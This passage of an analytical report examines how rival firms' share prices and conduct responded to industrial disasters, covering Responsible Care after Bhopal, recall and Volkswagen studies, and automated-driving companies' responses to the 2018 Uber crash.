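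This is the study's best evidence that the code itself had an effect, but it also depends on very few cases. The summary statistics imply that accidents at non-members before 1990 supplied about 4 percent of the observations, again equivalent to about four accidents. Those accidents are needed to tell whether accidents at members had been unusually costly before the code.

Members were no better protected than non-members when another firm had an accident; their shares did slightly worse, but the difference was not significant. A firm that joined therefore protected its competitors from its own accidents, while firms that stayed out could free ride. The share prices do not explain why members accepted this.

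Barnett (2007) offers a possible reason in *Tarred and Untarred by the Same Brush*, which measured how widely share prices swing (their volatility) rather than how far they fall after each accident. The volatility of chemical firms' shares rose after Bhopal. After the industry introduced Responsible Care, volatility fell for members but not for non-members. Investors generally regard more volatile shares as riskier, so members may have gained an advantage over non-members by appearing less risky.

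Both results can be true, because a member's shares could become steadier in general and still fall as far as other firms' when a competitor's plant explodes. But in Barnett and King's data, members tended to be larger and more focused on chemicals, so some of the difference in volatility may come from the kinds of firms that joined rather than from the effect of joining.

### Reactors, recalls and German cars

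The accident at Three Mile Island shows how much the answer can depend on the method. One of the two reactors at the Pennsylvania nuclear plant failed on 28 March 1979. Barrett, Heuson and Kolb (1986), in *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia*, describe a dramatic effect on the shares of the plant's owner, General Public Utilities, and on returns throughout the electricity industry. *Investor perceptions of nuclear power* reports that utilities with nuclear plants lost value relative to other utilities at the time of the accident and again in the summer of 1980, when it became clear that cleaning up after such an accident could cost more than $1 billion and that insurance would not cover all of it. If so, investors were reacting both to the accident and to what one would cost any owner.

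*More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* (Chen, Linke and Zumwalt, 1986) contradicted the earlier findings of *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983). The 1986 paper's standard event study showed losses in utility shares immediately after the accident. But the losses disappeared, for both nuclear and non-nuclear utilities, once the researchers corrected for a change in how strongly the shares followed the market and for the tendency of one period's returns to predict the next.

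The first correction matters because an event study treats a share's beta as constant. Research that Barnett cites found that after Bhopal, the betas of firms making hazardous chemicals fell by about 0.22, from just below 0.9. Suppose the market then rises by 5 percent. With the old beta of 0.9, the predicted rise is 4.5 percent, but a share with the new beta of 0.68 rises by 3.4 percent. The method records the difference of 1.1 percentage points as a loss, although the lower beta explains all of it.

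This can distort results measured over weeks or months, because the market may move a lot in that time. It is a smaller problem for Barnett and King, who used five-day windows and re-estimated beta before each accident. There is also reason to doubt the corrected result for Three Mile Island, because Chen and colleagues found no abnormal loss even for the plant's owner, which had a damaged reactor to clean up. Their method may be too insensitive to detect losses at other utilities.

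Product recalls provide more cases. As Barnett and King recount, Jarrell and Peltzman reported in 1985 that a drug company's recall reduced the value of a portfolio of 50 competitors' shares by 1 percent. They found an even stronger effect among carmakers. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly re-examined the study in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1988). The car result is questionable because General Motors had no recall to pay for and could expect to win some of its competitors' customers. Companies also have some choice over when to announce a recall, so recalls may coincide with other news more often than accidents do.

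The Volkswagen scandal provides better evidence, because researchers could examine sales as well as share prices. Bachmann and colleagues compared BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart with non-German carmakers in the United States. After the scandal, the annual sales growth of the three German brands fell by about 9 percentage points relative to the others. They still found a decline when they left out diesel cars, so buyers were not just rejecting the technology at the centre of the scandal. Shares in the other German carmakers also lost about 6 percent more than shares in non-German ones.

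This comparison cannot show whether the German brands lost sales overall, because the non-German carmakers may have gained customers from Volkswagen. Bachmann and colleagues therefore built a model of how buyers choose cars and used it to estimate what would have happened without each effect of the scandal. The table gives the estimates for 2016 from their 2019 revision.

| Effect on BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart | Cars sold | Value of sales |
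|---|---|---|
| Buyers moving away from Volkswagen | +398,032 | +$22.0 billion |
| Buyers moving away from diesel | −30,609 | −$0.7 billion |
| Buyers moving away from German brands | −472,084 | −$26.5 billion |
| Total | −104,661 | −$5.2 billion |

The total is the net of two much larger, opposing effects. Many buyers who might have chosen a Volkswagen would have bought another German car, but even more buyers turned against German cars altogether. The sizes of these effects depend on the model's assumptions about which cars buyers see as alternatives. Still, they show why a competitor's sales or share price can change little even when a scandal has large effects on it.

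Bachmann and colleagues attribute the third effect to the shared reputation of "German engineering", which the companies had promoted in their advertising. Internet searches for the other German brands did not rise after the scandal, so buyers do not seem to have checked whether those companies had cheated too. INSEAD Knowledge reports that positive sentiment about these brands fell on Twitter while negative sentiment stayed level, which suggests that people became less enthusiastic about BMW and Mercedes-Benz without becoming angry at them. Buyers' caution may have been justified, since authorities later linked many other carmakers to irregularities in diesel emissions.

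### When competitors gain

After the recall of Firestone tyres fitted to Ford Explorers, the shares of the main competing tyre and car companies rose significantly. *Market overreaction to product recall revisited* suggests that investors expected customers to switch to these competitors. In the same study, the recalling firms' shares initially lost about as much value as the worst-case estimates of the recall's cost, then recovered as the actual costs became known. A fall in competitors' shares measured over only five days might also be temporary.

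When a firm fails, its competitors can be harmed by their association with it, which researchers call the stigma effect, or gain the business it loses, which they call the competition effect. Much of the research on these effects concerns financial misconduct. Fryer (2014), in *Study shows that when firms behave badly, whole industry may suffer*, describes research by Srikanth Paruchuri and Vilmos Misangyi that found one firm's misconduct lowered the value of other firms in its industry that nobody had accused. But Kang, Thosuwanchot and Gomulya (2022), in *Mitigating industry contagion effects from financial reporting fraud*, argue that the harm may be smaller when investors expect competitors to take the offender's business.

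Whether a firm gains or loses from a peer's failure may depend on how closely the two compete. In *When an industry peer is accused of financial misconduct*, Naumovska and Lavie (2021) measured how much American software firms' products overlapped with those of an accused firm in their industry. Firms with high overlap could gain as substitutes, while the others suffered, as Naumovska explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *When Scandal Hits, It Pays to Resemble the Villain*. Sophisticated investors, who sort firms into finer categories, were especially likely to buy more shares in the closest competitors.

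A broad industry average can therefore miss both the harm from stigma and the gains from competition. *Stigma or Competition Effect* describes a U-shaped relationship: as overlap increases, stigma does more harm at first, and then competition brings gains. Its comparison of seven cases from seven countries suggests that the shape may vary with how common corporate crime is locally.

Among chemical companies, by contrast, those in the same line of business as the firm that had the accident did worse than the others. One likely reason is that an explosion may reveal a danger in a process that several firms use, whereas an accounting fraud reveals little about whether a competitor's software works. Another is that a small chemical accident may not drive away the responsible firm's customers, so its competitors may gain little business while still facing the same worried neighbours, insurers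 and legislators.

Bocconi University's account of Naumovska and Lavie's research advises close competitors to stress how similar their products are to the accused firm's, so that customers see them as a replacement. Firms that do not compete directly should stress how different they are. This advice makes sense for accounting misconduct, where the product still works. After a physical accident, a firm that stresses its similarity gives customers reason to expect the same accident from its own product. It can win those customers only by persuading them that its product does the same job without the same danger, and a safety commitment is one way to try.

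Event studies cannot show whether a peer firm's share price fell because investors expected a boycott, a new law or the discovery of the same fault at that firm.

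## What did chemical companies promise after Bhopal, and did their plants get safer?

The best-known promise to follow the Bhopal leak was Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes of practice for chemical companies. Canadian companies had written the principles before the leak, and American companies took nearly five years to adopt them, so Bhopal cannot be the programme's only cause. In the United States, members' plants probably had fewer serious accidents than they would have had outside the programme, although estimates of the difference vary widely. Researchers found no evidence that membership made plants cut pollution faster.

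### The Canadian principles came first

In November 1979, a train carrying chlorine, propane and other chemicals derailed and caught fire in Mississauga, Ontario. Nobody died, but about 240,000 people had to leave their homes. In *Our History*, the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada (CIAC) describes the accident as a wake-up call for industry leaders. In the same year the association, then called the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association, wrote a policy statement on Responsible Care. According to *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004), the statement was a single page of good intentions that bound nobody.

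The companies also knew before Bhopal that they shared a reputation. In the early 1980s, Dow Chemical's Canadian subsidiary measured how opinions of it changed with distance from its plants. People within six kilometres saw Dow differently from the rest of the industry, but people farther away judged it by the industry's reputation. Dow therefore could not win over most Canadians just by running its own plants well.

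In 1983, a dozen companies publicly signed the statement of principles, and the association asked the rest to follow. Several hesitated because their lawyers feared that after an accident a judge might use the principles to decide whether a company had taken reasonable care. The signed principles appeared in a government-commissioned report in February 1984, ten months before Bhopal, according to CIAC's *History of Responsible Care® Canada*.

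The association's board called a special meeting after the leak. By then 96 percent of members had voluntarily signed the commitment. The board voted unanimously to make it compulsory and urged every company to look for weaknesses in its safety practices. CIAC dates the vote to January 1985, while Moffet and colleagues place the change in 1984. Either way, it came within two months of the leak.

Bhopal therefore probably caused Canadian companies to make Responsible Care compulsory when they did, but it did not cause them to start it. The detailed requirements also came after the disaster. An advisory panel of outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates, first met in 1986 and went through six or seven drafts of each code. Companies might have agreed to such codes even without Bhopal, because the government was already reviewing its law on toxic substances and they feared stricter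 rules.

### Why American companies took five years

The American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, first responded with a narrower programme, Community Awareness and Emergency Response. Started in 1985, it encouraged plant managers to tell neighbours about hazards and to plan for emergencies with local officials. In August 1985 there was another leak, at a Union Carbide plant in Institute, West Virginia. In October 1986 Congress made much of what the programme encouraged compulsory in the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act.

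The Canadian association presented Responsible Care to its American counterpart in 1988. The American association, now called the American Chemistry Council, dates its adoption of the programme to that year in *Celebrating 40 Years of Responsible Care* (2025). But King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members ratified it in October 1989. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* says the board also decided in 1989 to make the programme a condition of membership, so 1990 was the first full year under that rule.

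| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1979 | Canadian association writes a one-page policy statement |
| February 1984 | Canadian companies publish signed principles |
| December 1984 | Gas leak at Bhopal |
| January 1985 | Canadian association makes the principles compulsory |
| 1985 | American association starts its community-awareness programme |
| October 1986 | Congress passes the right-to-know law |
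| 1988 | American plants file their first reports on toxic releases |
| October 1989 | American companies ratify Responsible Care |

American companies could have copied the Canadian principles in 1985, so something besides Bhopal must explain why they waited. Their worsening public standing may be the reason. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and the share with an unfavourable one rose from 40 to 58 percent. In the American association's mid-1987 survey of its members, the industry's poor image was "everyone's number-one or number-two problem".

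The right-to-know law is another possible explanation. It created the yearly reports on toxic releases, and the first reports, covering 1987, were due in July 1988, little more than a year before American companies ratified Responsible Care. The chemical industry looked worse than any other. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, cites figures that put its releases at 1.59 billion pounds, 44 percent of the national total. A company that expected bad publicity about its releases had reason to join a programme that promised to reduce them, regardless of Bhopal.

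The law cannot explain why Responsible Care exists, because Canadian companies made it compulsory years before Canada had a similar public register. (The Canadian government later drew on the association's emissions reports when it designed one.) But the law may explain why American companies acted in 1989 rather than 1985. Bhopal helped persuade Congress to pass the law, so part of the disaster's influence on American companies may have come through it.

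American companies may also have hoped to soften the accident rules that Congress passed in 1990.

Executives talked about both public opinion and regulation. Pierre Choquette, who ran the plastics division of the Canadian company NOVA, called Responsible Care "absolutely essential to the survival of our industry". An executive quoted by Gunningham said the major companies had concluded that they could not "advertise their way out of it". Jean Bélanger, president of the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association, warned that public mistrust could bring "harsh and perhaps unmanageable restrictions". The association's policy statement committed its members to ensuring that regulations were "realistic in terms of societal cost/benefit considerations".

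The executives made these remarks in 1990 and 1991, when the industry was promoting Responsible Care, so they are better evidence of how the industry justified the programme than of why it started it. Still, the remarks fit the motives of shared reputation and pre-emption better than learning, because none of the three men mentioned a particular fault at Bhopal that his own company needed to correct.

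Nash describes how the oil industry's association launched an environmental code in 1990, the year after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, which looks like the same pattern as after Bhopal. But the American textile industry launched one in 1992 without any disaster, because it hoped to distinguish its products from cheap imports.

### What the codes required

The American version had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in total. Two of the codes dealt with disasters like Bhopal. The process safety code covered preventing fires, explosions and leaks, and the community code covered informing neighbours and preparing for emergencies. The other four dealt with pollution, workers' health and safety, the transport of chemicals, and their safe use by customers.

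The codes specified what companies had to manage but not what results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

No one outside a company had to check its work. Each year the company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the report. At first, companies had no deadline for putting the codes into practice, and only a consultant who added up the results saw each company's results.

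The association had few ways to punish a company that did nothing. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by its own account it never did.

The trade association used embarrassment to get slow companies to catch up. At quarterly regional meetings, chief executives of leading companies pressed those that were behind. In 1996 the association set a deadline of December 1999 and began giving a board committee the names of companies that were still behind. Some companies reportedly resigned from it under the pressure.

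From 1994, members could also invite a team of industry managers and outsiders to inspect their management systems. The team might confirm that a company had a plan for a chemical spill on the road, but it did not judge whether the plan would work. The company owned the report and decided who could see it. About half the members had completed an inspection by July 2000. The association did not require audits by independent firms until after the period covered by the main studies of the programme.

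Nash summarises interviews at 16 medium-sized companies in 1995, which suggest that the codes meant very different things to different members. Some managers said they had done little more than write down their existing practices. At other companies, senior managers were closely involved and staff spoke of a completely new way of thinking. All 16 had begun checking the safety of the firms that transported their chemicals, and many interviewees thought better relations with neighbours were the whole point of the programme. In an association survey that year, 35 percent of the industry's employees did not know what Responsible Care was.

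### Members did not cut pollution faster

King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the release reports that the right-to-know law required, for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of those companies were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

Adding up pounds of chemicals would treat arsenic like rubbing alcohol, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how toxic they were. The weight was

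weight = 1 / (smallest accidental release, in pounds, that requires emergency action)

This threshold is one pound for highly toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for fairly harmless ones, so a pound of the first counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the second. King and Lenox then estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally release each year, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

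Companies with high releases for their line of business were more likely to be members when the programme began. In the following years, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to other plants in the same business. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for unrecorded, lasting differences between companies. But that test relied only on companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, and few did.

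King and Lenox also compared the years before and after 1990. Members cut their releases no faster after the programme began than before, while non-members cut theirs faster. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn the attention of activists and regulators to the companies outside it.

Members' plants were not necessarily getting dirtier. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction even if competitors outside the programme had done better. Canadian members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 percent between 1992 and 1999, but Moffet and colleagues attribute the reduction partly to legal targets and government schemes. Without a comparison to non-members, nobody can say how much Responsible Care contributed.

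In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that King and Lenox had not properly accounted for companies' reasons for joining. A company might join because its pollution is expensive to reduce and it wants a better image. It would then improve slowly even if the programme had no effect, which would make the programme look worse than it is. If the companies that join had already planned to clean up, the comparison would make the programme look better than it is.

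To get around this, they looked for instrumental variables, which are circumstances that influence a company's decision to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant being studied. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less because it already has to do some of the work. Joining also brings in all its other plants, including one in Louisiana where nothing else has changed. They can then estimate the effect of membership itself by comparing plants whose owners had more or fewer of these outside reasons to join. The method fails if Dow also learns from the New Jersey work how to clean up the Louisiana plant more cheaply.

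An early draft of the study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership had no significant effect on toxic air pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. The final version, from 2013, covered 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants.

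The average plant in the final study cut its pollution by about 4 percent a year. At that rate, a plant outside the programme would cut its pollution by 41 percent over 13 years. A member that started at the same level but ended 15.9 percent higher than that plant would have cut its pollution by 32 percent, putting it about three and a half years behind.

The exact figure deserves some caution because the same researchers found no clear effect in their draft, and the result depends heavily on the statistical adjustments. In the draft's unadjusted figures, members' pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6 percent for non-members. But members started from a higher level, and their plants were larger and in dirtier lines of business, so some adjustment is necessary. After adjustment, neither King and Lenox nor Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found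 that membership sped up the reductions.

### Members probably had fewer accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favourable conclusion about accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, which covers 2,963 American chemical plants from 1988 to 2001. They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Companies must report such accidents to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety.

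Members' plants had more accidents than non-members' plants, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. But members tended to run larger plants in more polluting lines of business, and such plants may be more dangerous whoever owns them. The useful comparison is with the rate the same plants would have had if their owners had not joined.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran again used an instrumental variable, this time based on how much of a company's toxic releases consisted of certain hazardous air pollutants that the law required companies to control. A company that released mostly these pollutants had to reduce them anyway, so it could join Responsible Care at little extra cost and get the good publicity. The table gives the resulting estimates for members' plants, in accidents per 100 plants a year.

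| Type of accident | Without the programme | With the programme | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
| Process-safety and code-related accidents | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |

The second row covers leaks, fires, explosions and similar accidents, plus any other accident in which investigators found a violation of an OSHA rule related to the codes. The estimated reductions are very large, at 69 percent for all accidents and 86 percent for those in the second row.

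But the two rows contradict each other. Every accident counted in the second row is also counted in the first, so the second row's rate can't be higher. Yet the estimate for plants without the programme is 6.70 in the second row and 4.31 in the first. Over the whole study, these figures would mean that the programme prevented about 456 accidents of the narrower kind but only 237 accidents in total. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated each row separately, with a method that doesn't require the estimates to be consistent.

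Both results are also statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than researchers usually apply. The estimated reduction in fatal accidents was not significant. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the programme reduced accidents, but 5.75 is not a believable estimate of the size of the reduction.

A second method, matching, gave a much smaller estimate. It compares members' plants with non-members' plants that are similar in observable characteristics, such as size. By this method, membership prevented 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Members actually had 1.59, which suggests that they would have had about 2.25 without the programme and that it reduced accidents by roughly 30 percent. Across the 1,037 members' plants in the study, that is about 7 fewer accidents a year, compared with 31 using the instrumental variable.

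The gap between 5.75 and 0.66 is partly due to the figures counting different things. The matching estimate, 0.66, covers all reported accidents, so it should be compared with 2.99, which is still more than four times as large.

The remaining difference comes from how each method handles unrecorded differences between plants. Matching assumes that plants with similar records are equally dangerous. If members' plants use riskier processes than the records show, matching compares them with safer plants and makes the programme look less effective than it was. The instrumental variable is meant to correct for this, and its results suggest that companies with unrecorded reasons to join also had unrecorded accident risks.

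However, the correction works only if a company's share of hazardous air pollutants has no connection with accidents except through membership. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the equipment for destroying toxic fumes is separate from the equipment for preventing injuries and explosions, and that different agencies regulate the two. This is plausible for the equipment but less so for the chemicals, because a company that releases mostly hazardous air pollutants may handle different materials from its competitors, and some materials catch fire more easily than others. Accidents are rare, at about 13 for every 1,000 plants a year, so even a weak connection could change the estimate a great deal.

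Matching may understate the benefit, but a 30 percent reduction is easier to believe than one of 69 or 86 percent for a programme with no outside checks. Even some of that 30 percent may be due to a rule OSHA issued in 1992 on process safety at plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. The rule applied to members and non-members alike, but if members had more of these plants, it would have prevented more accidents at members' plants.

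### Why safety and pollution could part ways

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran use cost to explain why the same companies, following the same codes, improved in one respect and not the other. A company can prevent some accidents just by being more careful. If the chief executive has to sign a yearly safety report and discuss it with competitors, managers are more likely to look for mistakes and correct them. Workers have good reason to cooperate, since they are the ones who get hurt. Having fewer accidents also saves the company money on insurance and compensation.

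Cutting pollution usually means redesigning a process or buying equipment to treat the waste. Both cost money, which attention alone does not provide. Companies often had little to gain from making these changes, because the law did not limit several of the chemicals they had to report.

Concern for their reputation may also have given companies more reason to prevent explosions than to cut steady releases. An explosion makes the news, and the public may blame the whole industry. Steady releases from a chimney attract less attention, even when the figures are public. King and Lenox argue that membership could work as a kind of insurance, since a company accused of environmental damage could reply that it followed the industry's accepted practices. A company with that protection might feel less pressure to clean up, but it would find that defense much harder to use after an explosion.

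This would also explain why joining could leave a plant's pollution higher than it would otherwise have been, while making the plant less likely to explode. But the increase in pollution is less certain than the lack of improvement, and it may be smaller than the figure of 15.9 percent suggests.

None of these studies shows whether American plants became safer because of Bhopal, since their data begin more than two years after the leak. If every chemical company had tightened its valves and retrained its operators in 1985, a comparison of members with non-members in the 1990s would not show the improvement.

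### Responsible Care today

Responsible Care reached its fortieth anniversary in Canada in 2025. By then, 64 national associations managed versions of it, and 96 of the world's 100 largest chemical producers took part, according to CIAC. The US program has changed a good deal since the period the studies cover. In the early 2000s, the association replaced the separate codes with a single management system, introduced independent audits and began publishing figures for each company.

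But the public has lost some influence over the American programme. According to the essay *Environmental Ethics*, the association abolished its public advisory panel in 2000 and the panel's replacement in 2006.

The American Chemistry Council reports that since 2017 its members have reduced transport incidents by about 35 percent, the most serious class of process-safety events by about 22 percent, and the rate of injuries and illnesses by more than 24 percent. Its *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* lists reductions of 6 percent in hazardous air pollutants and 39 percent in sulphur oxides relative to output. These figures compare members with their own past, not with companies outside the programme.

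## What did automated-driving companies do after the Uber and Cruise crashes?

In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. Neither crash led competitors to adopt a compulsory industry code like the one Canadian chemical companies adopted after Bhopal. After the Uber crash, a few companies paused their tests, but most carried on. Twenty months later, a group of carmakers published common standards for test drivers. Waymo published detailed safety figures after the Cruise crash, but it had begun doing so earlier.

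### What went wrong at Uber

On the night of 18 March 2018, Uber's modified Volvo was driving itself at 45 mph when Elaine Herzberg, 49, walked her bicycle across the road. The test driver, who was there to take over if the system failed, was streaming a television show on her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. When it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid her, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could only lessen the impact. Uber had also disabled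 the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests.

The NTSB was equally critical of how Uber supervised its drivers. Five months before the crash, the company had cut its crews from two people to one. Supervisors rarely looked at video from the cameras inside the cars. Uber had no safety division or corporate safety plan. It enforced its drug-testing policy so loosely that this driver had never taken a test, although impairment played no part in the crash.

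Competitors could have learned some of this before the report came out. Within days of the crash, police released video in which the driver appeared distracted, so any company could have started checking on its own drivers that week.

### Most competitors kept driving

The table lists the main responses and whether they dealt with the faults at Uber.

| Date | Company | Response | Did it address the faults at Uber? |
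|---|---|---|---|
| By 21 March 2018 | Toyota | Paused tests on public roads | No; it gave its drivers' feelings as the reason |
| Late March 2018 | nuTonomy, Optimus Ride | Paused tests in Boston at the city's request | Not by itself |
| Late March 2018 | Ford, GM, Nissan, BMW, Waymo | Carried on | No |
| 24 March 2018 | Waymo | Said its technology could handle such a situation | Only as a claim about its software |
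| 27 March 2018 | Nvidia | Announced a worldwide pause in tests | Possibly; it wanted to learn from the investigation |
| August 2018 | Ford | Published a safety self-assessment | Partly; it described two-person test crews |
| April 2019 | Ford, GM, Toyota | Founded a safety consortium | Not yet; it promised guidelines on testing |
| July 2019 | BMW, Daimler, Volkswagen, Intel and others | Published "Safety First for Automated Driving" | Partly; it covered design and validation |
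| November 2019 | The consortium | Published standards for test drivers | Yes for supervision, no for software |

Toyota paused its testing except on closed circuits. It said the crash might have "an emotional effect on our test drivers" (The Japan Times, 2018) and declined to speculate about the cause. The pause may have been considerate or even prudent, but Toyota did not say that it would change anything before resuming. City officials asked the two Boston companies to stop, according to MediaPost's *Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Paused; Uber Fatal Crash Video Released*, so those companies had less choice. nuTonomy's pause lasted a week.

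Nvidia's pause looks more like an attempt to learn. The company supplied Uber with some of its technology, and *NVIDIA Pauses Self-Driving Vehicle Testing* (Smith, 2018) reported that Nvidia wanted to see what the investigation found. Nvidia also stressed that its own driving system had not been in Uber's car. Its shares fell 7.8 percent on the day the news came out, according to *Nvidia halts self-driving tests in wake of Uber accident* (Free Malaysia Today, 2018). That figure is not adjusted for movements in the wider market, so some of the fall may have had other causes.

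Other companies kept testing. Automotive Fleet listed Ford, Nissan, GM and Waymo as still testing, and BMW said the crash would not affect its project, according to *Toyota suspends self-driving car tests after Uber death* (2018). Quartz's *Despite Uber's fatality, most carmakers are carrying on with self-driving tests* reported that GM kept to its plan to launch a car without a steering wheel in 2019. Continuing was not necessarily reckless, since a company with two attentive people in every car did not run the same risk as Uber. But the companies' decisions would have been easier to judge if they had said what they checked before continuing.

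### "We could do it better"

Six days after the Uber crash, Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, told car dealers that the company had "a lot of confidence" that its technology could handle such a situation. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported the remark as a claim that Waymo's software would probably have prevented the death. Waymo was already carrying passengers in Arizona without safety drivers and planned to start charging for rides that year, so it had an interest in persuading people that its cars were different from Uber's.

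Two suppliers made similar claims. Velodyne, which made laser sensors for Uber and others, said its equipment could detect the pedestrian. Mobileye, which makes collision-avoidance chips and sensors, ran the police video through its software and said it detected her one second before impact. Transport Topics' *Uber Isolated by Partners and Competitors in Aftermath of Crash* contrasted these comments with the custom in aviation, where competitors almost never comment on each other's accidents during an investigation.

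The suppliers' claims proved mostly irrelevant, because Uber's system had detected Herzberg much earlier but failed to identify her or predict her path, and then did not brake. Mobileye's test was harder in one respect, since it used poor-quality video rather than live sensors. But based on the NTSB's figures for speed and braking, a car that braked fully with one second's warning would still have hit her at about 13 mph.

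Waymo's claim was more relevant because it concerned the whole system. But outsiders could not check it, so it was not a costly signal. Waymo could have made the claim more informative by letting an outside laboratory run its cars through the same scenario. Shaun Kildare, of the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, argued that if the companies had evidence of better internal standards, regulators should set performance standards for everyone, which the companies may not have wanted.

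### The self-assessments as a test of timing

In September 2017, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, invited companies to publish safety self-assessments. Its guidance listed twelve topics to cover, including cybersecurity, crash protection and how a car detects and responds to objects. Because the invitation came before the crash, the dates when companies published their assessments offer a rough test of whether the crash prompted them to accept it.

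| Date | Self-assessments published |
|---|---|
| 4 January 2018 | 1 (Waymo) |
| 18 March 2018, the day of the crash | Probably 2 (Waymo and GM) |
| 10 September 2018 | 3 (Ford added) |
| Late February 2019 | From 12 companies, including Uber |
| June 2019 | 16 |
| 2020 | 23 |

Only one company filed a self-assessment in the six months after the Uber crash, or two if GM filed after it. GM's report appeared in early 2018, apparently before the crash. Other companies had time to file, because NHTSA estimates that a self-assessment takes 600 hours to write, which is fifteen weeks' work for one person or less than four weeks for a team of four.

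The other companies' explanations do not suggest much urgency. According to *Few Carmakers Submit Self-Driving Car Safety Reports* (Laing, 2018), Honda said it had "no plan" to file a safety report in the near future, Hyundai said it would not release anything at that point, and Toyota said it would continue to explore the idea. Volkswagen said it would file when it was ready to test in the United States.

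The number of filings rose from late 2018. The crash may have contributed after a delay, but several other developments could each have persuaded a company to file without it. Congress was considering bills that would have made safety assessments compulsory, and NHTSA was urging companies to publish. In July 2018, Pennsylvania began accepting a self-assessment as part of an application to test there, and two companies used theirs that way. In February 2019, NHTSA publicly praised the companies that had filed, in *U.S. Department of Transportation Recognizes Companies for Publicly Releasing AV Safety Self-Assessments*.

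The companies' reports did not closely follow what had gone wrong in the Uber crash. NHTSA had chosen the twelve topics before the crash, and they did not include the supervision of test drivers. Its guidance on how people interact with the system only encouraged companies to "consider" whether it was reasonable to monitor the driver's attention. Ford's report did say that every test car carried a safety driver and a co-pilot. GM's report also described two-person crews, but if the report came out before the crash, GM cannot have adopted them in response.

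In January 2018, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog complained in *Companies' Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments* that Waymo's report read "more like a marketing brochure", and it made the same complaint about all three reports in September. NHTSA's own presentation, *Perspective on Voluntary Safety Self-Assessments* (Williams, 2019), was less critical but acknowledged that some companies covered the topics at length while others took "a more basic approach".

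In November 2019, the NTSB noted that companies had filed 16 self-assessments, while 62 developers had permits to test in California alone. It blamed the assessments' uneven detail on cursory guidance, voluntary filing and a lack of evaluation. It recommended that NHTSA make them compulsory and check whether each company's safeguards were adequate, including its monitoring of test drivers. An NTSB investigator later said that some were detailed and technical while others were "marketing brochures", according to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*.

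Filing is still voluntary. NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* index links to reports from 26 companies and lists nine more companies whose links no longer work, including Uber. Tesla and Toyota appear in neither group, which means Toyota paused its tests and helped found the consortium without ever filing. This is a reason not to judge a company's response by a single kind of commitment.

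### The consortium and the 2019 paper

Ford, GM, Toyota and the engineering association SAE International founded the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) in April 2019, more than a year after the Uber crash. *SAE International, Ford, General Motors and Toyota Announce Formation of Consortium* (The Auto Channel, 2019) does not mention Uber. The founders promised to work on data sharing, safe testing and how automated vehicles interact with other people on the road. A Ford executive hoped to speed up standards "that can lead to rule making", so the companies were at least thinking about future regulation.

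Uber's self-driving unit became the consortium's first new member that August. Its membership raised the usual worry about adverse selection, because a company with a damaged reputation had much to gain from joining Ford and Toyota in a safety group. But Uber also knew firsthand how supervision could fail, and it had already made costly changes. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed cameras that alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

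The consortium published its first standards on 8 November 2019, eleven days before the NTSB adopted its report. They addressed several of the faults the NTSB described. AVSC (2019) recommended checking test drivers' records, screening them for drugs and training them to expect the system to fail. It also recommended at least two people in the car during early testing, so that one could concentrate on safety. It warned that drivers have to stay alert for longer as the technology improves and errors become rarer.

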